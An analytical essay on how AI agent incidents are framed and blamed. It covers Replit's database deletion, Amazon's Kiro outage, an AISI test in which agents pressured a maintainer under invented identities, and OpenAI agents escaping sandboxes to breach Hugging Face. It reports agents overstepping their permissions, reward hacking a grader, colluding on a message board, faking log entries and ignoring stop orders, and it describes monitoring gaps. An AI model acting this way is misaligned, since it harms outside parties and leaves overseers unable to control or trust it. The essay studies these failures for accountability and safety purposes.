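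*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". It is less clear whether this would work. The art experiment suggests that the tactic might help a company that uses someone else's AI but harm the company that built it. OpenAI both built and used the AI in the incidents Higgins described, and none of these experiments tested how the word "rogue" affects blame for a company in both roles. Carro and Lagnado's results also give developers little reason to expect that people will overlook them when assigning blame.

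### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person close to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it. Epstein and colleagues gave the example of a passenger who shouts at an airline employee about a cancelled flight. Crane, whom some readers blamed for the PocketOS loss, could be in a similar position, although he had more control over the outcome than the employee did.

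Persuading people to stop blaming software might make this problem worse. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set that included a case of data loss. At first they could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, or the AI itself, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

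Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user, rather than the company, in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had originally blamed the AI, depending on the calculation method. Even a small shift can cost a victim a lot of money. If a victim who lost $100,000 is assigned 1% of the fault, they can recover $99,000 under comparative negligence, which reduces compensation in proportion to fault, but nothing under contributory negligence, a stricter American rule.

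Replacing "the AI went rogue" with "AI is only a tool" may therefore fail to make companies more accountable, because people may blame the tool's user, who may have the least power to change its design. Naming a decision and the organisation that made it would be more precise. For example, "Railway's interface deleted volumes without a delay" identifies something to fix, whereas "a tool deleted the database" leaves it unclear who was using the tool.

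### The dispute over mental language

AI professionals also disagree about using mental language for AI. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 of them in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of news articles and social media posts. They found continuing disagreement over whether to describe AI as a passive tool or as something like a mind. They identified the need to assign responsibility as one reason people adopt such descriptions.

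Researchers disagree about whether experiments justify words such as "deceive" and "scheme". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Ape researchers were impressed by anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. After he published this, funders withdrew from the field. If the comparison is right, dramatic language could attract money to alignment research for a while and then cost it much more.

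Summerfield and colleagues objected to one paper's conclusion that language models "often know when they are being evaluated", which was based on the models' ability to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. By that reasoning, they wrote, a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones would know whether its own computer was indoors. They also criticised experiments in which researchers tell a model both to finish a task and to shut down, then describe its failure to shut down as resistance. A model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

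The dessert example is a good objection to the claim that a model wants to survive, but a weaker one to worrying about the behaviour, because an agent that sometimes ignores a shutdown command is a practical problem whatever the reason. Summerfield and colleagues did not dismiss such risks. They accepted that researchers can hardly avoid mental terms altogether and that some describe behaviour reasonably well. They also distinguished capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. They argued that a capable model is less dangerous if it reliably follows instructions, because people can tell it what to do.

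This concession allows a defence of describing AI systems in terms of goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which people treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour. A list of permissions shows everything an agent could do, but not which of those things it will try. At PocketOS, the token's permissions alone gave no reason to expect a deletion during a routine task.

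Researchers could test whether describing an agent by its goal helps them predict anything that its list of permissions doesn't. They could run the same agent many times with a spare token in a nearby file, giving it a working credential in half the runs and a broken one in the rest. The agent's permissions would be the same in every run, so they would give no reason to expect a difference. If the description "it tries to finish the task despite obstacles" is right, the agent should use the spare token more often when its own credential is broken, and should look for another way around the problem if the researchers remove the token. If neither happened, the description would be wrong.

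A test like this supports a limited use of mental language. It would justify saying that an agent pursues its task past the limits of its instructions, and engineers could use that finding to train the model differently and to decide which tokens to remove. It would not justify calling the agent "rogue", because engineers cannot predict anything specific about the next run from that word. A single incident also cannot establish a tendency. Summerfield and colleagues compared this to a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out. The player may have cheated or made a mistake, and an observer would need to see more calls to tell which.

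### From blame to a remedy

These experiments measured blame, payments, trust and concern, but did not ask people to choose between alignment research and access controls. A person who blames an agent could respond in several ways that do not support alignment research. Someone who wants a penalty has to direct it at a person or a company, and participants in the art experiment directed more of it at the technologist when the software was described as an agent. A developer facing larger penalties might fund research into its model's behaviour, but might also add an approval step, buy insurance or withdraw the product, whichever is cheapest.

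Readers may also respond with distrust. Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people articles that warned of catastrophic harm from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. The testing result is tentative because the questions differed before and after reading and the analysis had no comparison group. But it suggests that frightening accounts of AI could weaken support for safety research if readers conclude that the research won't work and prefer a ban.

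Such accounts do not seem to make people forget more ordinary harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI threatening humanity, while a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had inconsistent effects on concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. In one experiment, ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but in a larger one they rose by 0.11, a change indistinguishable from zero.

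People can worry more about runaway AI without worrying less about leaked passwords, but a manager with a fixed budget cannot spend the same dollar on both. Finding no trade-off in concern therefore does not rule out a trade-off in spending.

Blaming the company does not determine the remedy either, because a company that accepts full responsibility for its agents has reason both to narrow their permissions and to pay for better-behaved models.

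## How AI incidents have been reported, and who supplies the description

Researchers wrote the incident descriptions used in the experiments on blame. Outside those experiments, people learn about AI incidents from customers, companies, officials and security researchers, usually through a journalist. Most of these sources benefit from a particular version of events. If the agent frame dominated the news, it could affect budgets even if it changed each reader's mind only slightly. The large studies of AI news so far have not measured how often that frame appears.

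### What studies of AI news have counted

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined English-language online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find articles about the effects of AI, summarise the harmful effects and sort each into one of seven categories. They found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The model's sorting closely matched the researchers' own on a test sample of 300 harms.

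The share of articles that mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harms, such as lost jobs, ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa. The share that mentioned deliberate misuse ranged from 31% to 39%. About a fifth of the American articles mentioned safety failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to the incidents discussed here.

That category also shows why counting topics does not measure the agent frame. In the American examples, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak products, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails", while right-leaning outlets wrote about humanity losing control of its civilisation. Both count as safety failures, but only the second describes a machine beyond human control. Allaham and colleagues left outlets' framing of risks for future research.

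*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, covered 27 countries. Of 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks and only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, which included AI acting against human interests. GPT-4o matched human sorting less well this time, so the researchers reported only the six of twelve categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. This excluded system and operational risks, where a deleted database would most naturally belong. The two studies share authors, a news source and a period, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both missed most paywalled articles, and their period ended before coding agents began making headlines for deleting databases.

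Anthis and colleagues came closer, because they were looking for frames. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, using software that groups words by the contexts in which they appear. The groups included "humanlikeness", "human input", "cybersecurity" and "existential risk". They called these groups "atomic frames", meaning building blocks that writers can combine. An article could use words from both the "cybersecurity" and "humanlikeness" groups and still blame either the agent or the permissions it was given.

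In their interviews, AI professionals discussing who was responsible for harms such as bias most often blamed the data, which fits neither frame. They also tended to place AI on a single scale from tool to coworker, although other researchers measure the independence of the user and of the machine separately. A single scale makes it hard to say that an agent acted independently and that a person had also given it too much access.

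*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined who answered for AI failures, using all 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. The database's editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses, meaning public acknowledgements by the organisation that developed or deployed the system. Only five met that definition. The rest were reactions from outsiders such as victims and legislators, or statements that companies had given to journalists or regulators, often blaming a user or another firm. For example, when a hospital's sepsis predictor made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

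A response did not seem more likely when it was clear whom to hold responsible. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. The database therefore mostly contains what the press could find out, and rarely the account of the people with access to the logs. Richards and colleagues did not record whether each report blamed the AI or the access it had. They also warned against treating the number of reports as a measure of publicity, because a few contributors add many of them and stop when they run out of time.

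Researchers could measure the agent frame directly by collecting many articles about one incident and recording what cause each writer named and what remedy, if any, they proposed. Two people would code each headline and opening paragraph separately, to check that they agreed. Researchers would need to compare only articles about the same incident because agents behave worse in some incidents than in others, so a difference in wording between incidents may just reflect the facts.

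### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety operator, was in the driver's seat. The New York Times made the car the subject of its headline, "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona".

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, gave the first official explanation after seeing video from the car. She told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving, and that Uber was probably not at fault. The police had no commercial interest in the explanation, but it suited Uber and a state government that had tried to attract companies testing driverless cars.

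The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published its findings 20 months later. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her, discarded her earlier path each time, and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. The NTSB nevertheless identified the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's poor supervision of operators, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

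Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She resembles the person in Elish's moral crumple zone, although watching the road was her job. Uber added a second operator to each car, monitored operators in real time, left Volvo's braking switched on and changed how its software tracked pedestrians. Uber could change the system's behaviour as well as the controls around it because the company had built the driving software.

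Few AI incidents get such a thorough investigation. Richards and colleagues cite a later analysis by Carl Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk in the crash, ranging from technology to organisational culture. He could do so partly because investigators had published detailed reports, which most incidents in the database lack.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an AI agent that writes software on Replit's platform deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. It did so during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin supplied the first description, writing on X on 18 July that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze" (reproduced in SFist, 2025). Customers who complain vividly get attention, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days later. According to NDTV, he promised a refund and an investigation.

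Tom's Hardware also used "goes rogue" and repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". But Lemkin had also called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool", The Stack reported, and asked how anyone could use it for live work if it ignored orders.

Masad wrote that the agent had deleted the data, and he also faulted the system that permitted it, saying that this "should never be possible". His company sold the agent, so he had good reason to present the deletion as an engineering fault that the company could eliminate. The changes that Fortune (2025) listed were automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery of earlier versions, and a planning-only mode in which users could consult the agent without letting it edit their code.

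Lemkin complained that the agent did not obey an order to stop, and none of these changes would make it better at obeying one. Planning-only mode enforces the order from outside the agent. The changes also would not stop the agent from giving bad advice about recovery. It had told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he then recovered the data himself.

### Amazon and Kiro

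In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour interruption to one system in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper warned that such tools "can misbehave". The Tom's Hardware article *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* attributed the outages to "misbehaving AI agents".

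So the description came from insiders. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, but some employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, so sceptics may have welcomed the publicity. The insiders' account went beyond the agent frame, because they also said that the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them and that the engineers had not needed the usual second approval.

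Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer's permissions had been too broad and called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". In a public rebuttal, Amazon again blamed user error and said that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It also stressed that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. GeekWire noted that Amazon sells such agents to its cloud customers, which made a story about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome.

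Critics such as Brinsa and Higgins worry that companies will escape blame by calling an agent rogue. Amazon had the opposite incentive because it was selling the agent, and it could use the boundary frame to defend the product by blaming an engineer's access. Its comparison with other tools is correct about the permissions, but it does not show that a person fixing the same problem would have been as likely to delete the environment. Amazon's repairs included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

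A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone had deleted the reference before managers met to discuss it. Amazon disputed the coverage, saying that only one incident had involved AI tools and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it also said the cause was "unrelated to AI". These two statements are hard to reconcile unless Amazon does not count the agent's advice as a cause.

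An edit to an internal document could influence spending more than a headline could, because managers use such documents to make decisions. In this case the edit may not have mattered much, since the executive in charge still told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, according to CNBC. But Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

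### Moltbook's exposed database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Early coverage focused on what the agents seemed to be doing, such as founding a religion and discussing whether they were conscious. That attention benefited the site. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all its code.

Within days, the news site 404 Media reported that a security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found a different problem. Anyone could reach Moltbook's database and take over the agents' accounts. The security company Wiz found the same weakness independently. It reported that the database exposed about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses, and that some 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz sells products that look for such mistakes, so it gained from the publicity, but its claim was easy to check, and Moltbook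 secured the database within hours of hearing from the company.

The exposure also made the earlier stories less credible, because a startling post was poor evidence of what an agent had done if outsiders could post in its name. Investigators of a suspected rogue agent therefore need to check who had access to its account before drawing conclusions about its behaviour.

### The AI Security Institute's test

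The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether advanced models could help attackers. In late July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

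AISI's *Incident Report* was the first public account, and it contained both frames. AISI wrote that the agent had pursued its goal persistently and had begun to deceive without being told to. AISI also acknowledged that it had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, had misconfigured some of the prompts, and had no dedicated real-time monitoring. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, partly because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

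An institute set up to find dangerous behaviour benefits from finding some, and AISI said it existed to uncover behaviour like this. Admitting its own mistakes was less comfortable, so that part of its account is more credible. AISI also used cautious language, calling the behaviour "potentially deceptive" and saying it could not be certain when the agent had understood that its targets were real.

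Other writers were less cautious. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* both emphasised the agents' initiative. The software developer Simon Willison instead wrote in *Incident Report* that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

The experts Scientific American interviewed disagreed about the cause. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, like Brinsa, objected to the phrase "going rogue": "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies scheming, saw a stubborn tendency in several developers' models. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test with recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic,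 which made the models, commented on the test conditions and standards for test environments.

AISI's figures offer some support for Hobbhahn's view. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Agents went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. AISI had enabled internet access for the exercise, so access alone does not explain the difference. Greater skill might explain it, because a weaker model may be unable to exceed the scope even if it tried. The runs were also not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

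Afterwards, AISI began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and added checks that each task could be solved by the intended route. It also promised to analyse the incident from a security and an alignment perspective. This was the only explicit commitment to alignment work in these five cases.

This pattern can be explained more simply by who made the repairs and what they were fixing than by framing. AISI does not train the models it tests, and Moltbook's problem was an ordinary exposed database. Controls are also quick to install and easy to announce, whereas a change to a model's training may take months and never be announced. The repairs are therefore little evidence of whether the agent frame would lead a company that trains its own models to spend more on alignment.

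### What a database entry leaves out

Incident databases preserve descriptions for years after the headlines are gone, and their forms influence which details remain easy to find. The main public catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number and includes flaws that have not harmed anyone. The person filing an entry names the affected product and versions, describes the flaw and links to a public source, often the supplier's notice of a fix. Security teams can then check whether they use the product and track whether they have installed the fix.

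Contributors to the AI Incident Database start with a harm instead. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The main fields record the system's developer, its deployer and the people or groups harmed. Readers can use these fields to find incidents involving a particular company, but not to find every incident in which a credential had too much power. The form records organisations as well as a system, so it does not impose the agent frame. But it has no comparable field for the permission that allowed the harm or the repair that followed.

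The editors asked developers and deployers for their own accounts of incidents, in an attempt to adopt the cybersecurity practice of disclosure. Richards and colleagues found no sign that any company had submitted one directly, and the few official responses they identified contained almost nothing about what the company would do differently. One likely reason is that a company can repair its own AI service without explaining anything, whereas a software supplier has to tell its customers about a flaw so that they can install the fix.

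Some failures fit neither the CVE system nor the AI Incident Database well. CVE entries describe flaws in products, so one organisation's mistaken settings do not normally qualify, which would exclude Amazon's misconfigured access and AISI's decision to allow internet access. The AI Incident Database can include such cases, but readers would find them under the names of the AI systems and companies. For the Tempe crash, Uber would be listed as both developer and deployer, while Vasquez's phone use and Arizona's weak oversight would appear only in the accompanying text.

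NTSB reports are better suited to incidents with several causes. Investigators state a probable cause, list contributing factors and address recommendations to named organisations. After the Tempe crash, they made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and the federal road safety regulator, among others. The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation safety, but it has no investigators of its own and depends on what others have published.

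CVE and the AI Incident Database cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than the people and programs they replace. If a faulty script had deleted PocketOS's data, the event would not have counted as an AI incident, so the number of AI incidents does not measure how often scripts or employees cause the same damage. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this from public records. Amazon could check it by using its own logs to compare destructive errors per thousand changes between engineers and agents with the same permissions doing similar work.

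## OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion and what it changed

OpenAI trains its own models, so after an incident it can pay to improve the model's behavior as well as to strengthen its containment. It had reason to do both in the summer of 2026, and it published a long account of what it found and changed.

### The intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the agents could reach an internal service that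 supplied software packages.

From 8 July, agents used that service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents then used credentials already exposed online and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

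METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

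The agents gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face, because they could have passed the test without it. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check this. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in finding out how the grader worked.

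### Two accounts from one company

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement in the intrusion under the heading *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, and filed the notice under "Security". The heading describes the attacker, OpenAI, and the victim, Hugging Face, as partners and does not mention an attack. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called the notice "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

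Below the heading, OpenAI openly said its models had driven the intrusion and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It listed five actions: tighter infrastructure controls, a forensic investigation, a report to the supplier of the faulty package service, help for Hugging Face's defenders, and stronger protection during training and testing. In describing the last of these, it explicitly named alignment and monitoring. Three days later, a spokesperson called the incident "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

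The August account was much more explicit about behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the agents' actions misaligned and identified four patterns behind them: reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. The technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment.

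Those chapter titles do not reliably indicate which frame each chapter uses. In the security chapter, OpenAI mostly warned other companies about groups of agents that attack without human direction, the language of the agent frame. In the alignment chapter, it discussed broken tasks that people had left in the test and safeguards that people had not switched on.

OpenAI also had new information by the time it changed its description. The July notice was a preliminary account of what the agents had done to two companies' systems. By late August OpenAI had searched millions of training and test runs for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

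### Evidence that the models misbehaved

The most telling evidence predates the July tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet by breaking through the package service. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. It took administrator control of the computer, changed the time, and received a reward for succeeding. Melanie Mitchell's explanation of the AISI test, that a model asked to hack will hack, does not cover these cases, because nobody had asked these agents to hack.

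OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If going out of bounds sometimes earns one, a model should do it more often as training continues. OpenAI looked for this in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, from a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI's charts of these trends cover only that run, so they don't show how common the pattern is among its other models.

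Persistence mattered too. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part.

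This finding supports both frames. People wrote the broken tasks, and an agent with a solvable task would have had less reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents to coincide. But these conditions were not independent, since the persistent agents with impossible tasks were the ones that went looking for help and found the board. Any large collection of tasks will contain some broken ones, and customers want agents that persist. Repairing the 198 tasks would therefore fix what prompted this incident, but persistent agents would still tend to look elsewhere when given a task they cannot solve.

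METR's main contribution was evidence of what the agents wrote about their own conduct. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often recognised they were out of bounds, and found none that thought the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, but resumed when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

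The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession", because they produced it before and during the attack, not in answer to an angry question. It can still be an unreliable guide to why a model acts. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack, and METR warned that it could not rule out misleading analysis. The terms of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked, so METR's findings cannot settle whether training or the safeguards mattered more.

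### Evidence that the enclosure failed

OpenAI's account describes many human decisions. Many research jobs shared one set of credentials for the package service, and the agents' first message board, in May, required only those credentials. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

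Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during these tests, although OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June had not been enough.

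After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It found that this propensity can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the usual production setup, meaning the software and standing instructions that surround it when customers use it.

This result fits neither frame neatly. It supports the boundary frame in that the people running the July tests had chosen to leave the setup out. But the standing instructions include encouragement to stay within bounds and avoid harm, and they change what the model tries to do rather than what it can reach. In the terms used for PocketOS, they lower *p*, the chance of an attempt, and leave *q*, the chance that an attempt does serious harm, mostly unchanged. The result also shows that a cheap change in how people deploy a model can greatly alter its behaviour.

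The figure is also less certain than it looks. In its technical report, OpenAI described the experiments as preliminary and attributed the result to the ChatGPT setup in one place but to the setup of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The test may not have used the model that led the attack, since OpenAI had locked that model away by late July. A 100-fold fall in propensity also might not mean a 100-fold fall in harm. If it had cut the number of attackers from 700 to 7, the board might never have become busy enough to matter. But a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that started the attack, and one success may be enough for a group whose members share what they find.

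Still, unlike Anthropic's enclosure, OpenAI's was not simply left open. The agents got out by finding and combining flaws that nobody had known about.

### The claim that nothing "went rogue"

Many security professionals thought the summer's incidents were ordinary containment failures. In August, Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quoted several who blamed avoidable weaknesses in human-built test environments. Aviv Nahum, the head of Above Security, saw "preventable security mistakes" and no "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan, the head of Acalvio, argued that if safety testing depends entirely on the environment containing the model, the vulnerability is the environment, not the model.

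For this kind of test, Varadarajan has a good argument. A laboratory that removes a model's safeguards to measure how well it hacks should expect the model to attack whatever it can reach. The laboratory cannot rely on good behaviour after removing part of what produces it.

Others said agents had escaped before. Snehal Antani, the head of Horizon3.ai, told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*) that a prototype agent had got out of a home network in 2019, and that the laboratories' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners. Evan Peña of Armadin described an agent that tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic hacking exercise. Both recommended treating agents as insider threats, limiting their permissions and logging everything they do. Most of the people Axios quoted run security companies, and Axios noted a growing market for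 products that secure AI sandboxes, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

Their examples also involve misbehaviour. Peña called his agent "relentless" and said it would want to win at all costs. An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who may misuse it, so the advice to treat agents as insider threats assumes that they may act against instructions. If agents from different companies have been escaping since 2019, unrelated configuration mistakes don't fully explain the escapes.

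Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* objected to playing the incident down, because it was the first publicly known case in which AI agents planned and carried out such an attack autonomously. (The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The comparison with 2019 supports this. Antani's agent got through with a default password and a badly configured firewall, while OpenAI's agents discovered new flaws in two companies' systems. Better configuration would have stopped Antani's agent but might only have delayed OpenAI's.

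The practitioners are right to reject "rebellion", and METR's evidence supports them. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% faked some entries in small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader, though, and only rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. Alignment researchers can still make their case without a rebellion, because a system that knowingly breaks its instructions for a better score is not doing what its developers intend.

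Some people who sell safeguards do frame the incident around AI agents. In SecurityBrief UK, Garret Gross of Portnox recommended better access control for agents, while Nik Kairinos of RAIDS AI referred to OpenAI's "rogue" agents and called the episode a defining moment for AI safety.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced its measures in the July notice, the two August accounts, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The last of these divides safeguards into monitoring, alignment and security, almost the same three groups used here. The table combines overlapping announcements and leaves out the immediate clean-up, such as shutting down the research model and rebuilding the compromised systems.

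| Group | Measure | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Tighter limits on network access, enforced by independent layers | Engineering work and research delays, no figure |
| Security controls | Stronger sandboxes for untrusted code | Same shared cost |
| Security controls | Isolation or removal of vulnerable shared services, and fewer standing privileges | Same shared cost |
| Security controls | Regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences | Same shared cost |
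| Security controls | More security logging, sensors and tripwires | Same shared cost for logging, none for the rest |
| Security controls | Tighter access to model weights | None |
| Security controls | Tools for stopping tests quickly | None |
| Security controls | Reports of flaws to the package service's supplier, and access to OpenAI's models for Hugging Face's defenders | None |
| Behaviour monitoring | Monitoring of all training and tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol or a stronger model uses tools, and of all tool use by the new Astra models | About 20% of the inference compute monitored |
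| Behaviour monitoring | Round-the-clock alerts, with a pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | None |
| Alignment | More safety material, and stricter filtering of synthetic data, in early training | None |
| Alignment | Wider use of rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour, including cheating and dishonesty | None |
| Alignment | Rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | None |
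| Alignment | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | None |
| Alignment | Training to stay within the task and its permissions over long periods, and to avoid harming outside systems | None |
| Alignment | Thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears in training | None |
| Alignment | Broader tests and audits, including of models that OpenAI will never release | None |
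| Several groups | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Several groups | Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Delay with no stated end |
| Several groups | Transfer of staff to security, safety and alignment | Staff time, no number |
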